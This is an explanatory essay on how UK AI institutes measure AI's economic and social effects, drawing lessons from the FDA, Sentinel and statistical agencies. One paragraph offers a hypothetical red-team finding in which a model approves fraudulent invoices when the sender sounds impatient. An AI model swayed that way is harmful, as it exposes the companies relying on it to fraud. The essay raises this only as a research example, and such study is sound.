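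By November, Johnson was calling the combination of private data with tax records the holy grail of economic analysis, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. He said that AI companies had not refused any of the institute's requests and that other businesses had been candid, in confidence, about how AI was changing their jobs and pay. Linking the data was still an aim, and in June the government had promised only that AIEI would explore with HMRC and the ONS what data could be made available.

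A study using linked data could work like this:

1. A company tells AIEI when different parts of its business began using AI, and for what.
2. AIEI finds the company in HMRC's business register and uses its reference number to find its payroll records.
3. Statisticians remove the employees' names, then compare changes in hiring and pay at the company with those at similar companies that did not adopt AI.

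The last step is difficult because AIEI may not know which of the other companies use AI. Suppose using AI reduces a firm's hiring of young workers by 8%. All the volunteers use AI, but so do half of the firms in the comparison group:

estimated effect = −8% − (0.5 × −8%) = −4%

The study would find only half the true effect. More volunteers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. AIEI could correct the error if AI companies told it which firms were paying for their systems. Access to business accounts would be especially valuable because, according to Head Topics, published usage figures usually leave them out.

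Companies that volunteer to be studied are also self-selected. Large companies proud of how they have introduced AI may be more willing to let economists study them than companies that used it to cut staff. Tax records would help AIEI check for this because they include employers that don't volunteer. If firms in the study had already been growing faster than other firms of the same size and sector, AIEI would know not to treat their results as typical.

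The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK* welcomed the plan for AIEI but argued that it would need robust data to be effective. A permanent link to tax records would meet much of that need and would be useful even to economists who distrust AI companies' own figures.

### Whom the institutes try to hire

Job advertisements give some evidence of the skills each institute values. The requirements below come from AISI's advertisement for a Societal Impacts engineer and the AI Economics Institute's advertisement for a director.

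| | AISI research engineer | AIEI director |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Python; experience in data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development; enough machine learning to follow recent papers | Senior leadership; knowledge of AI and economic policy; work with a finance ministry or on complex economic policy; leading economic analysis under pressure |
| Desirable | Building data products; experiments with people and AI; training or testing advanced models; a specialism such as economics, criminology or AI safety | Work on technology, productivity or labour markets; leading research organisations |
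| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | £105,000 to £162,500 |

An applicant could get the AISI engineering job without any training in social science. But comparing that job with AIEI's director job is a weak way to compare the institutes, because an engineer mainly writes software and a director mainly runs an organisation. AIEI will need engineers too, and its advertisements for them may look much like AISI's.

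AISI's vacancies for research scientists give a better idea of what it wants people who design studies to know. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* with training in behavioural science and experience of machine-learning research. It also sought a computational social scientist, a researcher who studies social questions with large datasets and software. The requirements for another societal research post mention hierarchical regression, which HiBayES applies to model tests.

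By contrast, a later vacancy in the AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* (£115,000), lists tools including PyTorch (software for building neural networks) and computer vision. But the title describes a technical job, so the list is weak evidence about the team's other scientists. The advertisement also describes the team as researching how prevalent and how severe societal risks are. To estimate prevalence, the team needs someone who can design a sample, even if that person doesn't write code.

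Neither the engineer's job advertisement nor the director's lists experience in survey sampling or linking administrative records. AIEI might get those skills from its chief economist, whom it had not yet appointed in July, or from the analysts below. It could also borrow them from the ONS. Even an economist who has advised finance ministers for twenty years may know little about why people don't answer surveys.

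Job advertisements also can't show how an institute treats its staff after hiring them. Ten statisticians would make little difference if managers published a weak survey over their objections. Better evidence would include who got the advertised jobs, how long they stayed, and whether anyone had ever delayed a publication because the response rate was too low.

### What engineers and economists earn

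AISI pays its societal engineers well by civil-service standards. It adds a technical allowance to each person's base salary, and at the highest level the allowance is almost as large as the salary:

£74,605 base salary + £70,395 allowance = £145,000

AISI presumably offers such a large allowance because engineers with this experience can earn much more than the base salary in industry. AISI says it departs from the usual civil-service pay framework for digital jobs because it needs deep expertise in advanced AI.

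The top engineer's pay is £40,000 above the minimum for AIEI's director, who has to run a whole institute. Pensions reduce the gap, because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary and doesn't count the allowance:

top AISI engineer = £145,000 + 28.97% × £74,605 ≈ £166,600

AIEI director on the minimum salary = £105,000 + 28.97% × £105,000 ≈ £135,400

The director could negotiate up to £162,500, so the actual gap might be in the other direction. AIEI had not decided its other pay scales in July, when the job advertisement said the new director would help set them. Those scales matter because testers and statisticians will sometimes work on the same project. At one of AISI's middle levels, an engineer gets £85,000 to £95,000, of which only £47,355 is base salary. If AIEI offered an equally experienced econometrician the base salary alone, the econometrician would get about half as much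 and might look elsewhere.

AI companies now compete for economists as well as engineers. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* cites a paper by Anton Korinek of Anthropic and Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia on how AI could erode the tax base. Economists who want to study AI use may find a company's records as attractive as its salary. AIEI could offer them access to tax records, which AI companies can't, but it has to secure that access before it can use it to recruit.

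### Three teams inside Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic brought its red team, societal impacts team and economics team together in the Anthropic Institute. This is closer to a single institution for both evaluating models and measuring their society-wide effects than anything the British government has built, although it studies the effects of products that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic's researchers were already sharing methods. The Economic Index uses the same kind of analysis as Clio, and Miles McCain worked on both *Who's in Charge?* and Clio. Useful exchanges like these can happen without a merger.

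The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index combined a survey with usage records. Usage records alone would not have shown how many users were managers, and a survey alone would have had to ask people to describe everything they did with Claude. The project needed people who could write a questionnaire and engineers who could match the answers to conversations without exposing them, but it did not need a red-teamer's skill at making models fail.

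A project that used all three teams might start with red-teamers discovering that a model approves fraudulent invoices if the sender sounds impatient. The societal impacts team could then use logs to estimate how often companies let the model approve invoices without a person checking them. Economists could compare fraud losses and accounts-department employment at those companies with the same figures at similar companies that kept human approval. The Economic Index does something like the log analysis, and Anthropic's study of unemployment in exposed occupations resembles the economists' work. Connecting such studies to a specific weakness in a model would be a stronger reason to have red-teamers and economists in one institute.

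Anthropic also advises governments on what to do about job losses. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, it has proposed accounts holding capital for citizens and insurance against falling wages as immediate measures. More generous unemployment insurance would follow if unemployment reached recession levels, and new taxes with something like a universal basic income only if it rose to unprecedented levels. The official unemployment rate could show when to take each step, but governments would still disagree about whether AI was responsible. Anthropic would be publishing evidence on that question while having a financial interest in the answer, since some of the new taxes might fall on AI companies.

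Anthropic's commercial interest in AI doesn't make its results wrong. It published the finding that new hiring of young people in exposed occupations had fallen, which doesn't obviously promote AI. But outsiders can't draw their own sample of Claude conversations to see what Anthropic left out, and moving its economists into the same institute as its red-teamers doesn't change that.

### Why put testers and economists together?

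Access to models is the most obvious advantage of a single institution. AISI often receives systems before the public does, so economists working there could plan a trial around a new model and start it on release day. Outside researchers would still be recruiting participants, and by the time they were ready, people might refuse to work without the tool, as many of METR's developers did.

However, AISI's access is mostly not the kind AIEI needs. An economist measuring AI's effect on British hiring needs to know which firms use a model and when they started, and access to the model before its release doesn't provide that information. AIEI has negotiated separately with AI companies for usage data. If the developer agreed, AISI could give AIEI's researchers access for the occasional trial at launch, under the same security rules as its own staff.

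Early warning is a better argument. If testers learn in March that a model due out in June can settle ordinary insurance claims without help, economists have three months to ask insurers how many people they employ on claims, how long each claim takes and how often staff make mistakes. Tax records will preserve some of this history anyway, but without those questions nobody will have recorded the mistakes.

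In principle, AISI could warn a separate institute just as well, but its agreements with developers may prevent it from sharing results before release, and busy testers may not think to tell economists about results they consider minor. AISI could avoid the confidentiality problem by issuing a general forecast that doesn't name a model, such as that AI agents will probably be able to settle routine claims within a year. Someone at AISI would need to be responsible for writing these forecasts, and someone at AIEI would need a budget to act on them.

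Some warnings will be false alarms, because a model can do well on a test and still be of little use to an insurer whose records are on paper. It therefore makes sense to start with a cheap response, such as adding three questions to an existing survey, before committing to a five-year panel of claims handlers.

Shared engineering could also save money. Testers have software for running experiments with people, sorting text and storing sensitive data, and economists can use all of it. Another institute can copy the software, but it can't so easily copy an engineer's knowledge of why the text classifier makes mistakes on short conversations, so seconding engineers would help more than sharing a building. The savings on secure storage may also be small, because rules about who can see tax records differ from rules about who can see an unreleased model.

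### Why keep them apart?

Model releases are urgent and surveys usually aren't, so a director who is responsible for both may keep taking people off the survey. The total amount of testing need not be large. Suppose 12 important models come out each year and each needs four engineers for two weeks:

12 × 4 × 2 = 96 weeks of work, or about two full-time engineers

An institute with a hundred technical staff could easily spare two engineers. But if a developer moves a release forward to the fortnight when a survey is due, and the only people who know how to send out the survey have to test the model instead, that round of the survey would be lost.

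Management can prevent this by giving the survey its own staff and a multi-year contract with a fieldwork company. A separate institute such as AIEI has deadlines too. Its research agenda is meant to follow current policy questions, and in its advertisement for a director, it asks for experience of producing analysis under great time pressure. If the Treasury wants figures on AI and youth unemployment before a budget, AIEI's economists may have to drop their long-term work, just as AISI's engineers would for a new model.

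AISI handles unpublished weaknesses in AI systems and prefers recruits who could pass a counter-terrorism check. This secrecy causes a different problem, because people used to withholding results may apply the same caution to a job-loss estimate that would harm nobody if published. Economists also handle confidential data, however. Statisticians working with tax records must protect individual people and firms, but they can still publish totals. An institute could keep its data confidential while promising to release every main estimate on a date fixed in advance.

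Separating AIEI from AISI has not produced such a promise. AIEI will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, so someone in government can decide what to publish. If AIEI found that AI had sharply reduced graduate hiring, ministers who favour rapid adoption could prefer to keep the result as internal advice. Official statistics have independence rules to protect against this kind of pressure. Whether AIEI accepts similar rules will affect its credibility more than whether it is separate from AISI.

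How the work is divided also affects careers. A survey statistician may do excellent work for years without producing anything as noticeable as the discovery that a new model can carry out a cyberattack. If model testers decide promotions, they may undervalue the statistician, and AISI's technical allowance could make this worse if it went only to people with machine-learning skills. A separate institute such as AIEI gives economists managers who understand their work, but its few engineers could end up building data systems for people who can't judge the quality of those systems. A single institution could address both problems by having senior people in each field assess that field's staff and by paying both fields on comparable scales.

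The most serious argument for keeping the two institutes separate is that developers could use access to their models as leverage. AISI depends on developers to provide new models voluntarily. If it also published estimates of how many jobs those models had destroyed, a developer that disliked the estimates might delay giving AISI its next model for safety testing. AISI's director would then have a reason to soften findings about jobs, even if nobody made a threat. With two institutes, an angry developer could still refuse to help AIEI, but it would have less reason to punish AISI.

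How much protection this gives depends on how AIEI uses tax records. If its research relies mainly on data that the four AI companies and 20 or so employers choose to share, those companies will have leverage over AIEI too. They would have much less if AIEI could estimate the main effects from records that firms must submit by law and use voluntary data only for detail.

The government, like the companies, has an interest in the results. When Reeves announced the new institute, she also said she wanted Britain to have the fastest take-up of AI in the G7. In November 2025, the government appointed Johnson an AI ambassador to speed up adoption while helping to spread its benefits widely (MIT, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, 2025). He also co-directs a research centre on inequality at MIT, so he does more than promote the technology,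 but a sceptic could fairly ask whether someone with the ambassador's task should chair the institute that measures the results.

The Treasury also has a stake in the results. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the medium term, according to Head Topics. Over five years, this would raise output per worker by about 1%. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that AI adoption could decide whether the government has to cut spending. The Treasury would therefore welcome evidence of these gains and might be slower to publicise evidence against them.

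AISI has come closer to the same pressures. It is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses an AI Taskforce whose aims include promoting adoption, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser in September. She is now both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Having her in both roles may help ministers hear about dangers sooner. But labour-market research would be exposed to the government's interest in adoption whether it stayed at AIEI or moved back to AISI.

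## What do older agencies show about doing both?

AIEI is only a few months old, so agencies that have combined testing with measurement for decades give better evidence of what can go wrong. The closest parallel is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where some staff decide whether a company can sell a new drug, based mainly on trial results, and others look for harm among the people who later take it.

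### Two offices with unequal power

In September 2004 the maker of the arthritis painkiller Vioxx withdrew the drug after a trial showed that it caused serious heart problems. Critics told Congress that FDA had been too slow to act on evidence it had held since 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then studied how FDA handled drugs already on sale.

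GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) describes two FDA offices. The Office of New Drugs (the reviewing office) approved drugs and decided what to do if one on sale looked dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety (the safety office) analysed what was happening to patients but could only advise. In 2005 the reviewing office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. The safety office's main surveillance division completed about 600 safety analyses in 2004. The reviewing office requested 71% of them, and the division initiated only 7% itself. The office that had approved a drug therefore had a large say in whether the safety office analysed it.

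Deadlines also favoured reviewing new drugs over monitoring those already on sale. Drug companies had paid fees towards FDA's reviews since 1992, and FDA promised in return to work faster. By 2002 its target was to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months. It had no such targets for safety work after approval, according to the Institute of Medicine's chapter *A Culture of Safety* (2007). Reviewers told the Institute that they had little time to investigate problems with drugs already on the market.

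The two offices also trusted different evidence. Reviewers, mostly physicians, relied on randomised trials. The safety office's epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, relied on reports of side effects and records of ordinary care. Each side had good reason to doubt the other's data. FDA generally recommended that about 1,500 people take a long-term drug for a non-fatal condition before approval. If the drug harms one person in 10,000, a trial of that size has only about a 14% chance of including a case, whereas ten million users would include about 1,000. But studies of ordinary patients can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Several suggested that hormone replacement therapy was good for women's health, until a large trial in 2002 found that it might increase heart disease and cancer. The earlier studies had selection bias, because the women who chose hormones tended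 to be healthier and better educated.

Reports of side effects, which FDA receives at a rate of more than 400,000 a year, have a different weakness. Nobody knows what share of cases doctors report:

true number of cases = number of reports ÷ share of cases reported

Suppose a million people take each of two drugs, and the FDA receives 20 reports of side effects from the first and 10 from the second. If doctors report 10% of cases for the first drug and 2% for the second, the true totals are 200 and 500, so the drug with fewer reports is more dangerous.

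### How this affected decisions

In February 2004 the FDA asked outside advisers about reports of suicidal behaviour among children in trials of antidepressants. An epidemiologist in its safety office had already analysed data from those trials and linked the drugs to suicidal behaviour. The reviewing office considered his analysis too preliminary and did not let him present it. Its managers thought the drug companies might have classified suicidal behaviour inconsistently, so they had outside experts review the cases again. That October the FDA asked companies to add a boxed warning, its most serious kind, to the labels of all antidepressants.

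Checking the cases was reasonable, but the advisers should have heard the first analysis. The directors of the reviewing office and of FDA's drug centre both later told GAO that withholding it from the advisers was a mistake. Both sides used trial data, but they disagreed about how sure FDA had to be before it acted, and the reviewing office had the authority to decide.

The safety office also had to wait for a warning on another painkiller, Bextra. In March 2004 its staff estimated that Bextra's risk of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs, and recommended a boxed warning. The reviewers agreed about five months later, after requesting a further comparison.

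The safety staff were less clearly right about Arava, an arthritis drug they wanted withdrawn in 2002 because of liver damage. Reviewers argued that some cases did not meet the definition of acute liver failure and that the drug had not caused others. Managers in the safety office also disagreed with their staff's recommendation, and Arava stayed on sale with stronger warnings. But the reviewers kept the safety staff's analysis out of an advisory meeting in this case too.

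More power for the safety office might not have removed Vioxx any sooner, because the office lacked good data of its own. In 2001 its staff concluded that they could not tell from reports of side effects whether Vioxx caused heart problems, which are common among older people with arthritis anyway. A trial by the manufacturer had found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, and some FDA staff thought this justified earlier action.

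GAO chose cases with serious safety problems, and staff in both offices said they usually agreed, so these examples don't show how often the arrangement failed. GAO's evidence on routine communication is more worrying. Safety staff said their analyses sometimes vanished into a "black hole", with no reply from the reviewers. The safety office could not give GAO a list of the actions it had recommended in 2004 because it did not keep one.

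Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd sponsored a bill to create a separate centre for drugs already on sale, with the same authority as the existing drug centre, California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds* reports. The Institute of Medicine preferred to keep the offices together. Reviewers learn a great deal about a drug from years of studying its trials, and a separate centre might lose that knowledge. The Institute recommended putting a member of the safety office on every review team and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It accepted that Congress might have to impose larger changes if these measures failed.

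### After the 2007 law

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require companies to study a drug after approval, change its label and carry out plans for managing its risks. Before then, most such studies had depended on the company's agreement, and by one estimate companies completed only 24% of them between 1991 and 2003. Congress also let the FDA impose fines, but *Transnational pharmacogovernance* reported in 2018 that the agency had never fined companies with unfinished studies.

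Funding for the safety office, which FDA had renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, rose from about $31 million in 2006 to $71 million in 2008, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009). The reviewing office's funding rose from $115 million to $144 million over the same period, so the safety office's share of their combined funding went from 21% to 33%.

The safety office gained authority more slowly. In June 2008 the two directors signed FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which gave their offices' views "equal weight" on significant safety issues and sent unresolved disputes to the director of the drug centre. It also put the safety office in charge of reviewing studies of ordinary patients. But the agreement did not formally bind FDA, and it would have lapsed after a year if the centre had not renewed it in 2009.

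By the time of GAO's second audit, FDA had transferred only one decision to the safety office, the required approval of brand names before drugs go on sale. Officials planned to transfer two responsibilities for safety studies once the office had more staff and experience, but they set no date. Managers had similarly told the Institute of Medicine in 2006 that the office lacked trained staff and analytic skill. Withholding decisions for this reason can keep an office weak for a long time, because good people are less likely to join or stay if someone else makes the decisions.

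GAO also asked 52 employees about the changes. They were not a representative sample, but 39 thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006. Of the 22 reviewers, 14 considered the office an equal partner, while 17 of the 30 safety staff said the reviewers' view still carried more weight. Some safety staff said reviewers still distrusted epidemiological data. Replies to safety analyses had become more reliable, and FDA had a new system for tracking safety problems, with 394 open issues in July 2009. But the system still couldn't summarise the safety office's recommendations or whether anyone had acted on them.

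FDA had never resolved a scientific dispute through its formal procedure. The centre's director, who was also responsible for approvals, appointed the chair of each panel and made the final decision. Thirteen of the 52 employees had disagreed with FDA about something they thought could seriously harm public health. None of the thirteen had used the procedure, and six of them did not know it existed.

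### Asking insurers instead of drug companies

The 2007 law also told FDA to build a system for watching drugs on sale, which addressed the lack of data more directly. FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, and the resulting Sentinel System, which relies mainly on health-insurance claims, has been in full operation since 2016. It works like this:

1. Insurers and other data partners keep their own records but arrange them in a shared format, so that a prescription or hospital stay looks the same in every dataset.
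2. FDA's scientists choose a standard program and specify the drug, the outcome, the dates and a comparison group.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns summary results.
4. Analysts combine the results.

Suppose the partners report 60 hospital admissions among 40,000 new users of a drug and 40 among 40,000 similar patients taking an older one. FDA can then estimate that the risk is 1.5 times as high with the new drug, without collecting 80,000 people's medical records.

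FDA's Sentinel system had 128.7 million people currently enrolled in April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). FDA must now decide that reports of side effects and Sentinel are not enough to answer a safety question before it can order a company to run a study. It therefore has to consider data that don't come from the drug's manufacturer first. Under a similar rule, an institute studying AI would depend less on developers.

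Sentinel has been better at checking suspicions than at raising them. In one case, doctors described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low after treatment with nadolol, a heart drug in the beta-blocker class. FDA used Sentinel to find out how children were using beta-blockers and how often those children developed low blood sugar, then approved new warnings. FDA also searches Sentinel for harms that nobody suspects. By the 2025 assessment, these searches had produced two alerts that FDA considered worth investigating, and it closed both without a full evaluation. More generally, *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* finds few public examples of such searches leading to regulatory action, and cites a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals in which only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data. For AI, red-teamers could supply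 many of the suspicions, and an institute with population data could check them.

The results can also justify loosening a rule. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, so an FDA programme required patients to have regular blood tests. Sentinel data showed how doctors were using the drug and how closely they followed the testing rules. FDA considered these findings along with other evidence and ended the programme in June 2025.

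Outside researchers have found it hard to check FDA's decisions. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 603 possible safety problems, or "signals", that FDA had identified from side-effect reports between 2008 and 2019. FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and 78% of those led to regulatory action (HealthDay, 2022). The researchers then looked for evidence supporting FDA's actions on the signals from 2014 and 2015. Published studies supported only about a third of these actions, and public assessments from FDA's Sentinel monitoring system supported none (Schneider, *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, 2022). Sentinel was not fully operating when those signals appeared, which may partly explain the second result. Outsiders also can't tell whether FDA had good evidence that it did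 not publish.

FDA's Sentinel system has insurance claims for more than a hundred million people, but claims alone could not answer some of FDA's questions because they lack many clinical details, such as test results and how ill a patient was. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* sets out a plan to link these claims to electronic health records, and Sentinel has since added such a dataset.

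### Statisticians inside a tax office and a road-safety agency

Some agencies keep their statisticians further from operational decisions. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a Statistics of Income division, which publishes figures on incomes and taxes. Congress has required such statistics since 1916. Tax inspectors mostly audit returns that look wrong, much as red-teamers look for prompts that will make a model fail. The division instead draws random samples of returns and weights them to represent all taxpayers. An average over the audited returns would make taxpayers look far more dishonest than they are.

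The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and can order recalls. Its National Center for Statistics and Analysis has recorded every fatal crash on the country's public roads since 1975. The agency needs both kinds of evidence. In the 1990s, investigations of real crashes showed that airbags designed to protect an average-sized man were killing some children and small adults. In 2000 the agency added small female and child dummies to the required tests. Model testers could likewise use population data to find out who their tests leave out.

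Statistics of Income has legal protections that the road-safety centre lacks. Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which the White House budget office issued in 2014, requires federal statistical agencies to produce relevant, accurate and objective figures and to protect the confidentiality of the people who supply the data. Congress put these duties into law in 2018. A regulation that took effect in December 2024, often called the trust regulation, requires parent departments, among other things, to let their statisticians decide what to publish and when. These rules cover only the 16 agencies and units that the budget office has formally recognised, and the road-safety centre is not one of them.

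Tax law further protects Statistics of Income by making it a crime to disclose a return without authority. The road-safety centre relies more on publishing its records of fatal crashes, with names removed. Outside researchers can recalculate its totals and would notice if it left out an inconvenient group of cars. An institute that measures AI's effects could publish survey data in the same way, but not individual tax records.

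The rules have limits even where they apply. The budget office can rewrite a regulation more easily than Congress can change a law. The trust regulation also covers the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it did not stop President Trump from firing the bureau's head in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

Britain places many of its statisticians inside ordinary departments, but they also belong to a government-wide profession. The profession has its own entry standards, and statisticians can move between departments without leaving it. Each department has a head of profession for statistics, who answers to the National Statistician on professional matters. Under the Code of Practice for Statistics, the head of profession, not a minister, decides the methods, content and timing of official statistics. Ministers can normally see the figures no more than 24 hours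 before publication. But these protections are strongest for official statistics, and a department can avoid them by treating a study as internal analysis.

| | Statistics of Income | Road-safety centre | Statisticians in a UK department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Samples of tax returns | Records of fatal crashes | Surveys and administrative records |
| Who decides what to publish | The division | The road-safety agency | The head of profession, for official statistics |
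| Main outside check | The trust regulation | Public data | A separate statistics regulator |
| Power to order action | None | None | None |

### Protecting the slower work

A testing body that takes on social measurement needs to give it a separate budget that can't be spent on urgent tests. Between 2002 and 2005, FDA's programme for patient studies with outside researchers received less than $1 million a year, when a single long-term safety trial might have cost $3 million to $7 million. A 2007 law reserved part of drug companies' fees for safety work after approval. In 2008 those fees supplied $55 million of the $139 million that FDA's drug centre spent on that work. Governments could similarly charge AI developers to fund social measurement. A levy fixed in law would give developers less influence than fees they renegotiate every few years, as drug companies do.

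The people who produce an estimate also need control over its publication. At the FDA, the reviewing office could keep a colleague's analysis from outside advisers. Under the British code, a manager who disliked an official statistic could publish a reply but could not delay the figures. AI institutes might similarly fix the release date in advance and let testers add their objections in an appendix.

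Respondents have to trust that an answer they give for research won't lead to an inspection, and the institute has to know that a company can't cut off access to data after an unwelcome result. Sentinel's arrangement helps with privacy because the partners keep their own records. It does less to guarantee continued access unless the institute also has contracts or legal powers that last longer than one study.

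Statisticians will stay longer if they can earn promotion for good statistical work. The FDA reorganised its safety office's project managers in 2006 and increased their posts to 25. By July 2009 it had filled 20, but only one of the 20 had held the job since the reorganisation. An official blamed the turnover on expanded responsibilities and possibly a lack of training. Britain's government-wide profession for statisticians offers a partial remedy, since a statistician in a small team can seek promotion elsewhere and still be judged by other statisticians.

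The power to trigger action is harder to combine with independence. Firms would give less honest answers to a statistical office that could fine them, so there is good reason for the units in the table to have no such power. But FDA's safety staff had no power either, and colleagues could ignore them. One compromise would be to let the measurement team demand a written response. If it found that an AI system was giving many patients dangerous advice, the testers would have 60 days to retest the system or publish their reasons for not doing so. A public list of open recommendations would show whether the testers had replied. FDA's tracking system could not show this in 2009.

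### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Reviewers and epidemiologists in FDA's two offices both studied people, counted the same heart attacks and knew why a comparison group matters, yet the Institute of Medicine heard that they were "speaking different languages". Machine-learning engineers and econometricians have less training in common, so a similar merger could easily go worse. However, they may have less to fight over. FDA's offices fought partly because both claimed expertise on whether a drug was too dangerous, while an engineer may be happy to leave an estimate of wages to an economist.

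A drug also stays the same for decades. FDA approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease in 2016, and in 2023 Sentinel finished a study of serious infections among Crohn's patients taking the drug. The result was still useful because doctors were prescribing the same molecule. After seven years, hardly anyone would be using the same AI model. Researchers would have to study a type of system, such as agents that settle insurance claims, and use model tests to judge whether the latest version was similar enough for old results to apply. AI has one advantage, because new models attract users quickly. FDA had planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs when it approved them, and seven of those studies were still waiting on checks of whether enough people were taking the drug.

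Medical records are also better suited to this kind of monitoring than AI records are. An insurer's files can show both when a patient started a drug and when the patient went to hospital. For AI, different organisations hold the records of use and the records of later harm. Running the same program separately on each organisation's records, as Sentinel does, would not be enough unless those records were linked first.

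FDA also studies a narrower question than AI institutes do, mainly what a drug does to the people who take it. Public-health agencies do much of the measuring when a drug affects everyone else, as antibiotics do by helping resistant bacteria spread. The Institute of Medicine's argument for keeping the offices together depends on reviewers knowing things about a drug that help explain harm to its users. That argument applies fairly well to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a tester may know which questions produce it, but less well to a fall in graduate hiring across firms that use a dozen different models, since knowing about any one model explains little of the fall.
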